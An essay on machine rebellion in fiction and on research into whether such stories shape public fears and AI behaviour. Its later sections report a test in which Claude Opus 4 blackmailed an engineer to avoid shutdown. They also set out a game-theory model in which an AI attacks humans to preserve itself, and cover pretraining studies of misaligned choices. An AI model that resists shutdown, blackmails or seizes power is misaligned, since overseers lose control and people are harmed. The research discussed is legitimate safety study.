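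*Excession* (1996) shows what Minds do when they aren't looking after people. An unexplained object appears in space, and the Minds argue about it in long exchanges of messages. A few of them secretly manoeuvre a cruel species called the Affront into a war, to give the Culture an excuse to deal with it. The machines are the real protagonists, as Fetlińska argues in *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series*, and most of the humans have little idea what is going on.

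One ship in the novel, the *Grey Area*, does punish people. It finds an old man who helped carry out a genocide, enters his mind while he sleeps, and makes him experience his victims' suffering until he dies. The ship is retaliating for a wrong done to others, not to itself. The other Minds are disgusted by the *Grey Area* and avoid it, mainly because it reads minds without permission.

Banks never explains how the first AIs went from being property to running the Culture, which is the period a revenge story would cover. He told Roberts (2014) that he had never worked out the Culture's early history, and that he was interested in the fully formed society.

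Many readers doubt that humans are free in the Culture. A commenter on the MetaFilter thread *The Culture represents the place we might hope to get to* finds it hard not to see them as the Minds' pets. The society is equal only because the Minds want it to be, and Banks presumes that they do. The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* describes monitoring that makes it difficult to get away with anything. A small robot called a slap-drone follows a murderer around to make sure he doesn't do it again. According to ibobev's summary, *Re-examining Iain M. Banks' Culture Novels as Dystopian AI Governance*, readers can miss how bad this is because most of the novels take the point of view of the Culture's members.

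That last point isn't true of the first novel, *Consider Phlebas* (1987), whose hero fights the Culture and detests its machines. Banks told Roberts that he had tried hard to make the Culture look like the villains at the start, though he admitted that he probably endorsed its views too much. People can leave the Culture if they dislike it, and those who stay vote on anything that affects them. On a starship, though, the votes don't count for much, because the passengers can't make the ship listen. Banks writes that even the most arrogant ship "at least pretends to listen" when its guests ask for a detour to watch a supernova.

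## Can machines in fiction win their freedom without a war?

Unlike Banks, some writers have built whole stories around how machines stop being property. In some of these stories, the machines get free without a massacre, by going to court, winning an argument, marching in the streets or walking away. But they often have to please people first, or become more like them.

An early courtroom example is Clifford Simak's story "How-2" (1954), in which a company sues to recover a robot it sent to a customer by mistake. The court rules that robots are free.

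### Andrew goes to court

The household robot Andrew, whom Hampton compares to a domestic slave, first appeared in Asimov's story "The Bicentennial Man". Liptak recounts in *The Semisesquicentennial Man* that Asimov wrote it for an anthology that fell through. The story came out elsewhere in February 1976, in time for the American bicentennial, and won the Hugo, Nebula and Locus awards.

In Asimov's *The Bicentennial Man*, a robot named Andrew carves wood so beautifully that his owner, Gerald Martin, sells the work and puts half the money in an account in Andrew's name. After about thirty years, Andrew offers Martin all his savings, nearly $600,000, for his freedom. Martin is offended and stalks off. His daughter, whom Andrew calls Little Miss, tells him that Andrew only wants "a form of words" and that his loyalty is built in.

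Opponents bring a class action, and their attorney argues that only a human being can be free. Little Miss tells the judge that freedom would give Andrew everything "and cost us nothing". When the judge asks what more he could do if he were free, Andrew says he could perhaps do no more than he does now, but he would do it with greater joy. He adds that only someone who wishes for freedom can be free, and that he wishes for it. This persuades the judge, who rules that nobody may deny freedom to an object "with a mind advanced enough to grasp the concept and desire the state".

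The ruling doesn't require a robot to resemble a human, but it would free few robots besides Andrew. A robot surgeon in the opening scene says that obedience is its pleasure, so it would fail the second half of the test, which requires wanting freedom. That requirement gives a company a reason to build machines that don't want to be free. Andrew's manufacturer, U.S. Robots, also stops making robots with minds as flexible as his.

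Freedom gives Andrew little protection, because the Three Laws still make him obey people. While he is on his way to the library, two young men order him to undress and stand on his head. They are discussing whether to make him take himself apart when Little Miss's son George arrives and scares them off with a bluff. George's law firm then spends years fighting for robot rights in court, while George campaigns in public. Eventually the legislature bans orders that harm robots, but the law has many exceptions and weak penalties.

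Andrew next asks the law to recognise him as human. He has a practical reason, since anyone in authority can have a robot dismantled without a trial. By now he has a humanlike body, and he has used his patents on artificial organs to make U.S. Robots give him a way to eat. His lawyers bring a case they intend to lose, arguing that a man with an artificial heart is no longer human, so nobody has to pay what they owe him. They lose at every level, and the World Court finally rules that a human body remains human no matter how many artificial parts it has.

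But the court also treats a living brain as essential to being human, and Andrew's is made of metal. He has a surgeon alter it so that it will run down within about a year. His approaching death sways the public, which his inventions had failed to do, and the World President declares him a man on his two-hundredth birthday.

In Asimov's story, Andrew gives up his savings, then his metal body, then his life. The research director at U.S. Robots calls becoming a man "a puny ambition" because Andrew is already better than one. Andrew never considers revenge. Asimov writes that he is "incapable of resenting" the people who don't accept him as free, and the First Law stops him from hurting anyone. The story therefore leaves open whether a machine that could resent people would be as patient.

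### The case for doubt

"The Measure of a Man", an episode of *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, was first broadcast in February 1989. Its writer, Melinda Snodgrass, was a former attorney, according to StarTrek.com's *"The Measure of a Man" – 26 Years Later* (2015). In the episode, a scientist named Bruce Maddox wants to take apart Data, an android officer, to learn how to build more like him. Data doubts that Maddox can put him back together properly, so he refuses and resigns. Maddox replies that Data is the property of Starfleet, the service they both belong to, and so can't resign.

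Phillipa Louvois, the local legal officer, agrees with Maddox at first. Data's captain, Jean-Luc Picard, demands a hearing. Louvois is short of staff, so she orders William Riker, Data's friend, to argue against him. Riker points out that a man built Data and wrote his software. He then switches Data off and says "Pinocchio is broken", a line recorded in TrekCore's *Episode Quotes*.

During a recess, Guinan, who runs the ship's bar, reminds Picard that many worlds have had "disposable creatures" to do their dirty work. Picard realizes that if Maddox succeeds there will be many Datas, and a ruling that one is property would make them all slaves. Back in court, he asks Maddox what makes a being sentient. Maddox lists intelligence, self-awareness and consciousness. Picard shows that Data has the first two, and nobody in the room can say how to measure the third.

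According to DeCandido's *Star Trek* rewatch (2011), Louvois says in her ruling that she doesn't know whether Data has a soul, or whether she has one herself, but that he should be free to find out. Data can therefore refuse Maddox's procedure.

The winning argument is that if nobody can tell whether a being is conscious, and a mistake could enslave thousands, the being should get the benefit of the doubt. Unlike Andrew, Data doesn't have to become human, or even prove that he is conscious. But the same argument would protect any machine clever enough to leave people unsure, including one with no inner life. Bryson would avoid the problem by not building such a machine.

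Data holds no grudge against Maddox: he turns down the procedure but encourages him to continue his research and stay in touch. The ruling covers only Data, though, and later *Star Trek* writers made use of that limit. In "Author, Author", a 2001 episode of *Star Trek: Voyager*, a holographic doctor wins control of a novel he has written. The arbitrator accepts that he is an artist but declines to rule that he is a person. In the last scene, holograms identical to him are working in a mine.

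### Sokrates talks to the robots

In the novelist Jo Walton's Thessaly trilogy, the goddess Athene sets up a city based on Plato's *Republic*. She fills it with admirers of Plato from many centuries and thousands of children, and brings robots from the future to do the heavy work. The adults treat the robots as tools until Sokrates arrives and starts asking the robots questions, as he does with everybody. The robots can't speak, but one plants crocus bulbs that spell out a reply when they flower.

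The city's founders then have to consider whether they have been keeping slaves. The robot that planted the bulbs takes the name Crocus, becomes a citizen and a philosopher, and narrates part of the third novel. Dihal's *Enslaved Minds* compares the trilogy with real slave revolts, but Crocus gains citizenship through conversation. This depends on luck, because someone had to think of asking a robot a question and then notice its answer in a flower bed.

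Winning the argument doesn't protect most of the robots. The citizens have come to see them as fellow thinkers, but the robots still belong to the goddess Athene. At the end of the first book, Sokrates debates her in public about what she has done to the children and the robots. She loses her temper, turns him into a gadfly and leaves, taking all but two of the robots with her.

### Letting the player decide

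In the game *Detroit: Become Human* (2018), the player decides whether the machines' revolt is peaceful. Its developer announced in Quantic Dream's *Detroit* (2026) that the game had sold more than 15 million copies, so many people have made that decision.

In the video game Detroit: Become Human, set in 2038, androids do much of Detroit's work. Markus, an android who cares for an old man, breaks free of his programming during a burglary, and police shoot him. He wakes up in a landfill among broken androids, finds a group of runaways on an abandoned ship, and becomes their leader. When they free androids from shops at night, the player can have them wreck the area or leave peaceful messages. When police block a march, the player can have Markus stand his ground, retreat or attack. At the end, Markus leads either a demonstration or an assault on the camps where the authorities are destroying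 androids.

One choice is about revenge. After two policemen shoot several unarmed androids, Markus has the officers at his mercy and can execute them or let them go. Killing them would be retaliation, since they are no longer a threat.

The game tracks public opinion. If Markus stays violent, people come to see androids as terrorists, and Tech4Gamers' *Detroit* points out that this also makes it harder for Kara, a runaway housekeeper android, to find refuge. If he stays peaceful and the public is sympathetic enough, the president calls off the soldiers and opens talks. When the soldiers point their guns at the last demonstrators, Markus can win people over by starting a song or kissing another android. Violence can also work if the androids' assault succeeds and drives the army out of the city.

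After each chapter, the game shows what percentage of players made each choice. *Moral Minds in Gaming* used these figures to study the whole game. It classed 73.21% of the game's decisions as morally relevant and found that players tended overall to behave morally. This suggests that most people who play a mistreated machine don't seek chances to be cruel. It is little evidence of what a real machine would do, especially as players know that the game records their choices.

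### Borrowing the civil rights movement

Early in the game, Markus rides in an android compartment at the back of a bus. The A.V. Club's *Detroit* cites this as an example of the game's lack of subtlety, noting that his designers made him look like a light-skinned black man. Metro Times' *Detroit*, a round-up in a Detroit newspaper, quotes a GameSpot critic who objected to letting players choose "we have a dream" as a protest slogan, and another critic who complains that the city's own history of race and class is hard to find in the game. The reviewer for Vice calls the civil rights allusions "paper-thin" and would have preferred a story about how employers use automation against workers.

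A critic at Kotaku Australia makes the more serious complaint that the androids are both people and not people until the player makes a choice. *Detroit* constantly ties its androids to real people whom others treated as less than human, and whether those people were human was never an open question. The ambiguity might be fine in a game that didn't make this comparison.

Tompkins (2021) defends the game in *Acts of Becoming*, arguing that reviewers who accused it of lazy tropes missed much of its historical symbolism. That may be a good answer to the charge that the allusions are shallow, but not to Kotaku Australia's critic, because the more closely the androids' story follows black history, the worse it looks to leave their personhood up to the player.

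### Does freedom have to be earned?

A common objection to these stories is that peaceful machines have to earn their freedom by pleasing people or imitating them. Andrew makes his owners rich, and Markus's followers may live or die depending on whether a television audience likes a song. Even Picard asks Data in court about a dead crewmate, and Data seems more human when he admits that they were intimate. A rude, ugly or untalented machine might have just as strong a claim to freedom, but it would have a much harder time winning it in these plots.

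The objection applies best to the second half of Andrew's story, when he can't get a secure right to life without becoming human. It applies less well to the earlier ruling, in which he wins his liberty by wanting it, before he has a human body, or to Data's case, in which Louvois frees him because she is unsure what he is. The 1999 film of *Bicentennial Man* also makes Andrew's freedom look like a private family matter. SF Encyclopedia's *Bicentennial Man* notes that he gets his freedom without any hint of wider social realities, and that people of colour are kept out of sight until a black judge appears at the end.

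In the stories' defence, people won many real freedoms through law and persuasion. Freitas (1985), in *The Legal Rights of Robots*, points out that the law has at various times treated black people, women, children, foreigners and Jews as nonpersons. Much of that changed through courts, votes and campaigns. Some enslaved Americans won their freedom by suing for it. Brophy (2017), in a review of research on the subject, writes that courts in the Old South recognised some rights of African Americans.

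The courts could also fail them. Dred Scott sued in 1846 because he had lived on free soil. *Dred and Harriet Scott* (Pinsker, 2012) describes the eleven-year case, which ended when the Supreme Court ruled seven to two that he wasn't a citizen and couldn't sue. He and his family were free less than three months later, but only because a new owner chose to release them (*Freeing Dred Scott*, Commonplace). Ending slavery across the country took a civil war.

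This history is a good defence of stories about courts, but a weaker one of stories in which a machine must charm people first. A legal right is valuable largely because people can rely on it even when nobody likes them. Scott's claim was based on where he had lived, and he didn't have to show that he was a gifted artist or that he loved the family who owned him.

### Leaving without permission

The robots in Gabe Ibáñez's film *Autómata* (2014) live on an Earth ruined by radiation, under two rules: they must not harm any form of life, and they must not alter themselves or other robots. They don't ask anyone to free them, but some begin to break the second rule by repairing themselves. Jacq Vaucan, an investigator for the company that makes them, looks for the person who tampered with them but learns that nobody did.

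As they travel into the desert, the robots become less humanlike. Madrid (2021) argues in *Uncanny Faces* that their makers gave them human features only to suit the jobs they did for people. Cleo, a robot built for sex work, has a wig and a humanlike mask. She loses the wig on the journey and doesn't bother to pick it up. The robots then build a machine that looks like an insect and can't talk, which Madrid takes to mean that it doesn't need to communicate with humans. At the end, Cleo and this machine cross a canyon into land too radioactive for people to survive in, and Cleo takes off her mask.

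Andrew becomes more human at every step, while Cleo gives up the human features that other people chose for her. She doesn't have to convince a judge or win over the public, but no law protects her, and her freedom depends on living somewhere humans can't follow.

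## Do uprising stories shape what people expect of AI?

Surveys show that many people have heard the idea that AI might overpower us, and dislike it. It is much harder to show that they got this opinion from films or novels, though critics of uprising stories usually assume that audiences believe the stories. The main studies also don't distinguish machines that want revenge from machines that are dangerous for other reasons.

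### A British survey

Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people online for *Scary Robots* (2019) and weighted the answers to match the UK population. The 85% who had heard of AI then judged eight statements, one for each of the hopes and fears that Cave and Dihal had found in an earlier study of 300 works. For each statement, respondents marked whether they had heard the idea before, how they felt about it from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited), and how likely they thought it was to come true. The table gives the results for four of the eight statements, counting scores of 1 to 3 as concerned and 8 to 10 as likely.

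| Statement | Had heard it | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers become more powerful than us (uprising) | 44% | 45% | 30% |
| We rely on machines too much, and they replace people (obsolescence) | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| We come to prefer AI's company to other people's (alienation) | 20% | 51% | 18% |
| Computers make daily life easier (ease) | 53% | 13% | 48% |

The statement about uprising doesn't mention a revolt, so the 30% who thought it likely were not necessarily all expecting a robot war. Some could have been picturing a computer that is better at running a bank.

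Only a fifth of respondents had heard of the idea of alienation, but it worried slightly more people than uprising did. This doesn't fit the view that famous stories caused the fear, because then the best-known ideas should worry people most. People can evidently find an idea about AI disturbing the first time they read it.

Cave and colleagues also asked people to describe AI in their own words. Of the 622 who did, a quarter mentioned robots, but only 14 mentioned fiction. Two named *The Terminator*. Six named Steven Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, perhaps because its title is the term they were trying to explain. These numbers are too small to show whether fiction shapes what people expect of AI, and people may pick up an idea from a film without remembering where they got it.

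Men were more likely than women to have heard the uprising idea (48% compared with 39%). Cave and colleagues suggest that this is because science fiction was aimed at adolescent boys for most of its history. They were more surprised that people with lower incomes and less education were less familiar with it, since tabloids often put pictures of the Terminator next to news about AI. Cave and colleagues didn't ask which films people had seen, so their survey can't show whether people who watch uprising films are more afraid of AI than people who don't.

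### The "killer robots" experiment

Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, asked about films in their study of attitudes to autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of using science fiction to scare the public.

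In an article for Good Authority, Young and Carpenter summarise their 2018 study of a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. They asked people which films and series they had seen from a list of hits, several of them about killer robots. Half answered this before the questions about autonomous weapons and half afterwards, so that only the first group had films on their minds when they gave their opinions. Young and Carpenter also tested whether the phrase "killer robots" made people more hostile to the weapons.

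Neither the phrase nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose the weapons, and their opposition was stronger if they were asked the film questions first. Young and Carpenter call the effect on these fans strong, but their summary gives no figure.

The link between watching science fiction and opposing the weapons is only a correlation. The films may have made fans wary, or people who already worried about technology may have sought out films about it. The effect of question order is better evidence of cause, because Young and Carpenter controlled the order. It suggests that fans draw on films when they form an opinion, at least if someone has just mentioned the films. But this result comes from a small part of the sample, where chance findings are more common.

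The lack of an effect on everyone else is also weaker evidence against science fiction's influence than it seems, because a list of film titles is a very small exposure compared with decades of watching science fiction, and everyone in America may already have heard of the Terminator. Still, few respondents mentioned science fiction when they explained their views in their own words. They gave philosophical, moral and tactical reasons, and a person can reasonably oppose a weapon that picks its own targets without expecting it to rebel. Carpenter concludes on the blog Duck of Minerva that campaigners are "channeling popular concern about autonomous systems, not manufacturing it".

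In an earlier experiment, the psychologist Markus Appel and colleagues showed some people a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role and showed others a different film. The first group ended up with a clearer understanding of humanoid robots, and people with a clearer understanding tended to feel more connected to them. So a robot film can make robots seem less strange, even though people who have watched more science fiction tend to be more opposed to robot weapons. Both findings can be true, since a person can feel at ease with a robot butler and still want to ban robot soldiers, but together they make it hard to claim that science fiction simply frightens people. Bode (2024), in *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*, concluded that we still know relatively little about whether stories about AI influence the public.

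### Futures people can picture

More recently, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) studied whether films limit what people can imagine. For *Envisioning AI futures*, they interviewed 60 students in Budapest, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25, after ChatGPT came out. None of the students was studying science or engineering, and 45 said they didn't like science fiction. Vicsek and Pinter asked them to imagine a very bad future with AI and a very good one, and separately asked what they thought would really happen.

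The students found it easy to describe bad futures. About a third used a film title as shorthand, and one answered, "Like the Matrix!" Their good futures were vaguer and closer to the present, with better hospitals and robots that wash the dishes. Across all 60 interviews, students mentioned only *Star Wars*, *Elysium* and *Her* as positive examples.

Fifty of the 60 people brought up science fiction without prompting. Eight said it hadn't influenced them, but seven of them had brought it up themselves. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

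The students didn't take the films as predictions. Most thought the films greatly exaggerated some truth, and put the worst outcomes one or two hundred years away. A few disliked the gloom so much that they became more optimistic about AI. Students in the second round, many of whom had used ChatGPT or similar tools, relied less on films and worried more about misinformation and jobs.

The interviews covered a small group of educated young people in one city, and without a comparison group they can't show what the films caused. Asking people to imagine a terrible future also invites them to describe a film. But if Vicsek and Pinter are right, surveying only people's expectations would miss part of the influence of uprising stories, because a person can reject *The Matrix* as a forecast and still be unable to describe any other future in as much detail.

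### Harm without malice

Many researchers who consider AI dangerous are irritated by the revenge story, because they expect the harm to have a different cause. In 2015 a teacher asked the physicist Stephen Hawking what to tell students about AI. He replied that "the real risk with AI isn't malice but competence" (Future of Life Institute, *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*). He gave the example of someone in charge of a hydroelectric project who doesn't hate ants but drowns them by flooding a valley with an anthill in it. An AI that was extremely good at achieving its goals could treat us the same way if our survival wasn't one of them.

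Hawking's flood is close to harm by obedience if people gave the AI its goal. But developers can't be sure what goals a trained system ends up with, so it might pursue something that nobody ordered. Behaviour that goes against what the developers intend is called misalignment. A misaligned AI would also have a reason to resist being switched off, since it could do little towards its goal afterwards. The resulting violence could look like defence or domination on screen, even if the AI held no grudge.

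Salib and Goldstein (2026) present a current version of this view in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a Virginia Law Review article. They write that dangerous misalignment doesn't require AIs "to be conscious, to be evil, or to hate humans". It requires only a capable system with the wrong goal, and they argue that companies are on course to build one.

Yudkowsky criticized the use of films as evidence in a 2007 essay, "The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence". He noticed that people would start a discussion of AI by bringing up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*, as though these were cases from history. Filmmakers choose what to include based on what makes a good story. A careful forecaster can assign probabilities to many possible outcomes, but a storyteller has to pick one and fill in the details. Yudkowsky worried that people then start from the film and adjust their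 expectations a little, when they should have started somewhere else. The revenge story is a good example, since it depends on a chain of five claims.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio made a more technical complaint in 2019, shortly before *Terminator: Dark Fate* opened. He told the BBC, as quoted by Futurism, that the films' picture of AI is "really not coherent with the current understanding of how AI systems are built". At the time, most AI systems could do only one narrow task, such as playing a board game. News outlets had nevertheless used stills from the films to illustrate quite small advances, according to BBC News' *Why Terminator*.

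Bengio has since become much more worried. The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct* reports his warning that very intelligent machines could develop "preservation goals" and threaten our existence within a decade. In a World Economic Forum podcast, he says it is surprising to see signs of self-preservation in today's systems. He could consistently hold both views, because AI can be dangerous even if a film misrepresents how engineers build it.

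If the complaint is about motive, it is also slightly unfair to *The Terminator*. Skynet acts in self-defence, which is much closer than revenge to what Bengio now fears.

### A reason to fight without a grudge

Salib and Goldstein agree that a dangerous AI doesn't have to hate anyone, but they think the law's treatment of AI could still lead to war. Under current law an AI is property, and its owner can delete it, retrain it or keep everything it earns. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80%. The AI will want to prevent this, because it can't pursue its goals after deletion. If it resists, the police and the government will take the owner's side, so the AI has a reason to see everyone as an opponent.

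The model is a game between two players, "AI" and "humans", who can each attack or ignore the other. Attacks by humans include shutting the AI down or retraining it. An attack by the AI means permanently taking away people's power, because anything less would let them strike back. The numbers are how much each side gets.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
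| **AI ignores** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

If the humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by holding back. If they leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Either way, it should attack. The humans face the same choice and reach the same conclusion, so both sides end up with 1,000 when they could have had 3,000 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, since it already expects the humans to attack.

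Only the ranking of the numbers matters. Salib and Goldstein assume that the winner gains control of the loser's resources, that war destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, that attacking is better than being attacked, and that war is most wasteful when both sides attack.

Nothing in the table depends on what happened before the game. An AI with kind owners would face the same numbers as one with cruel owners, and the humans have the same reason to attack as the AI does. An avenger might give up something to see an enemy suffer, but neither of these players would. The AI attacks mostly to defend itself and partly to dominate, because it also wants the resources people are using.

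Salib and Goldstein then consider giving AIs a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed, while still letting owners work them as hard as they like. In their example, an AI that obeys gets a payoff of 1,500 and the humans who exploit it get 3,500. The AI does better by obeying than by fighting back, so there is peace. But if people stop exploiting the AI, its best move is to attack, which gets it 5,000 rather than the 3,000 it would get from living side by side with them. Under the revenge assumption, we would instead expect people to be safer if they treated their machines better.

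This peace is also fragile. If a surprise attack yielded 3,999 instead of 5,000, no version of the right would work. The humans would have to give up more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile for the AI, which would leave them with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone.

Salib and Goldstein's preferred solution is to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue, as corporations can. These are roughly the economic rights that the robots in *Automatic Noodle* lack. A contract between humans and AIs not to destroy each other would be worthless, because a breach might leave no court to enforce it. But an AI could design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and then keep making deals. In their example, each side gains 3 from every trade, while a successful surprise attack gains the attacker 5,000 once and ends all trade. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001,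 more than it would have gained by attacking.

Salib and Goldstein, like Locke, see the lack of a court as a cause of conflict, but they don't have to claim that anyone has wronged the machine.

One objection is that Salib and Goldstein chose payoffs that make war look inevitable. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) treats a similar confrontation as an assurance game, in which each side will keep the peace if it trusts the other to do so. The result depends on whether an AI that people trust would gain more by fighting or by cooperating. If we lower the reward for a surprise attack in their table from 5,000 to 2,500, an AI that expects to be left alone does better by not attacking. Peace is then possible without giving AIs new rights, although mutual fear could still start a war.

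Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other models are reasonable, and say they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to solve. That makes it a good test of a remedy, but gives us less reason to believe that conflict is the default. Nobody has measured these payoffs, so the game shows how a war could start without resentment, but not how likely one is.

Their remedy is also limited, because it works only while an AI has something to lose in a war and something to gain from trade. If the first AIs considered for rights are too powerful to meet either condition, they write, "We are dead either way." Some experts also fear that rights for AI would make it illegal to switch off a dangerous system. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) answers that courts already resolve conflicts between different people's rights, and could do the same for people and AIs.

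### Has the revenge story helped?

One argument for uprising stories is that they get people talking. Some of the students in Budapest said that dark films had made them think about the ethical risks of technology, and many could discuss human control of AI without technical training because they could refer to *The Matrix*. Carpenter found that the phrase "killer robots" seemed to affect press coverage of the campaign for a ban, though it didn't change people's opinions. A story that attracts journalists' attention may be useful to campaigners even if it is unrealistic.

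Critics say uprising stories get people talking about the wrong thing. Cave and colleagues worry that picturing AI as a robot with a gun draws attention away from problems like biased algorithms. The vivid disasters the students imagined were mostly set a century or more in the future, and people rarely feel much urgency about something so far away. Vicsek and Pinter add that people may dismiss a real danger because it sounds like a film.

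Both sides mostly discuss uprising stories in general. The revenge motive seems harder to defend than the uprising itself, because a massacre would get the public's attention whatever the machine's motive, and stories about revenge lead people to look for the wrong warning sign. Someone who expects a dangerous AI to be angry may trust a polite one with the wrong goal. Someone else may reasonably decide that software can't bear a grudge, and then also dismiss Hawking's warning, even though it doesn't depend on malice. The engineer in his example floods an anthill only because it is in the way of a hydroelectric project.

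## Can stories about rebellious AI make real AI systems misbehave?

Developers train language models on internet text, which includes plot summaries of *The Terminator* and years of argument about whether AI will kill everyone. Some researchers worry that a model could learn from this text how an AI usually behaves, and then behave that way itself. They call this hypothesis self-fulfilling misalignment, after *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, a 2025 post by Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who writes as TurnTrout.

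To predict text well during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model has to learn how different kinds of characters tend to behave. If the characters called "AI" often lie to their makers or resist shutdown, lying and resisting become more likely continuations of any text about an AI. When the developer then gives the model an instruction such as "You are an AI assistant", the model has to continue a text in which it plays an AI itself, and it may draw on what it learned about the others. It doesn't have to believe the stories or hold a grudge to do this, just as a person can imitate a pirate without having met one.

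This is a broader version of Yudkowsky's old concession that an AI might copy retaliation from human literature. The habit matters only if it survives post-training, the later stage when developers train a model to be helpful and honest. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Turner himself says the hypothesis is still "pretty hypothetical".

### Training models on different text

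Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained small language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), for about $35,000 each. The training text came to about 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One model got ordinary web text, and another got web text with most of the material about AI removed. Two more got the ordinary text plus about 1% of invented documents in which an AI faces a dilemma. The AI misbehaves in the documents given to one of these models and behaves well in those given to the other.

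They then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with a situation and two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own. The invented documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they test whether a model learned anything more general. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action, before and after post-training. The post-training figures come from tests in which the model was also told to be helpful, honest and harmless.

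| Training text | Matched questions, before | Held-out questions, before | Matched questions, after | Held-out questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

The figures from before post-training mostly support the hypothesis. The models made better choices when text about AI was removed, and adding text about well-behaved AI helped far more. That improvement carried over to the held-out questions and lasted through post-training.

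The 45% is harder to interpret than the 9%, because a model that guessed would score 50%. The researchers asked every question with the options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would also score 50%, and the model trained on ordinary text had the strongest tendency of this kind. Part of its apparent misbehaviour may therefore be confusion. Guessing can't explain a score of 9%, though the invented documents were close to sample answers for the matched questions. The researchers also did only one training run for each mix of text, so chance differences between runs could explain some of the smaller gaps.

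### Results that don't fit

The documents about misaligned AI had a weak effect, raising bad choices by six percentage points on the matched questions and making no difference on the held-out ones. After post-training, the model that had seen them made 21% bad choices, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. This counts against the idea that bad examples simply teach bad behaviour.

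Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to misconduct may make such behavior easier to correct in later training, though they don't have a full explanation. In the middle of its training, the same model became much better behaved while it was still receiving documents about misaligned AI.

Timing seems to matter. Saving the documents about bad AI for the last 1% of pretraining raised the rate of bad choices to about 74% on the matched questions and 68% on the held-out ones. Post-training lowered these rates to 43% and 38%, still worse than the ordinary model's. This is the study's best evidence that text about bad AI can do lasting harm, but developers don't normally concentrate such text at the end of pretraining.

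Good examples also didn't prevent misbehavior caused by later training. The researchers trained all four models further on harmful advice about medicine, money or extreme sports. Such narrow training can make a model misbehave much more widely, and it did so in all four. After training on reckless financial advice, the model that had learned from stories of well-behaved AI answered a question about ruling the world as a film's evil computer might, by recommending "absolute censorship".

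### How much of the "AI text" was fiction?

The filter removed much more than uprising stories. It discarded any document containing a listed term, such as HAL 9000, Skynet, OpenAI, Anthropic or "transformer", the name of a common design for language models. It also discarded documents that combined a word like "robot" with a word like "kills". Only 32 of its 685 terms were names of science fiction machines. Altogether it flagged about 9% of the pretraining text, including a news report about a university discussion of military ethics that mentioned a robot for finding land mines.

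The drop from 45% to 31% can't show that fiction was responsible. The cause could be news coverage, or safety researchers' technical papers on how an AI might deceive its developers. The invented documents mixed these sources too, imitating research papers, news articles and textbook chapters as well as science fiction and film summaries. To isolate the effect of fiction, someone would have to remove the stories and leave the research in, then do the reverse.

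Safety researchers' own warnings could be part of the problem. Some readers told the AI Futures Project, the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, to stop publishing for this reason. Tice and colleagues used that scenario as a source for some of their questions. The group's reply, *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, argues that the internet already has thousands of stories about good and bad AIs, and millions about good and bad people, so one more makes little difference. If the effect turned out to be serious, AI companies could leave such material out of their training text, which would be far easier than getting everyone to stop discussing the subject.

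The experiment supports the point about a single story, because the added documents came to more than five billion tokens, as much text as tens of thousands of novels. The experiment doesn't establish whether the stories have an effect together.

### Blackmail by Claude

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took up the same subject because one of its own models misbehaved in a test. The test gives an AI access to company emails showing that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which the AI could use to blackmail him. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in up to 96% of trials, and other developers' models sometimes did too.

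Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, published in May 2026, considers two main explanations for the misbehaviour. Post-training might have accidentally rewarded it, or it might have come from the pretrained model and post-training failed to remove it. Anthropic now thinks it came largely from the pretrained model. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations, with almost no practice at acting independently with tools such as email.

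The longer technical version, *Teaching Claude Why* by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), proposes that Claude treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AI characters. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude misbehaved considerably more often when the prompt gave the AI a different name. That fits the idea that safety training had improved the model's behavior as Claude but not as other characters, although it still misbehaved at a high rate under its own name.

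Kutasov and colleagues then tried to change those expectations. They trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have, and on fictional stories about admirable AIs. Training on a large set of both cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. They narrated a character's thoughts as it set boundaries or stayed calm under criticism. In one comparison, adding about 12,000 of these stories to the constitution documents reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Stories alone also helped in a smaller experiment.

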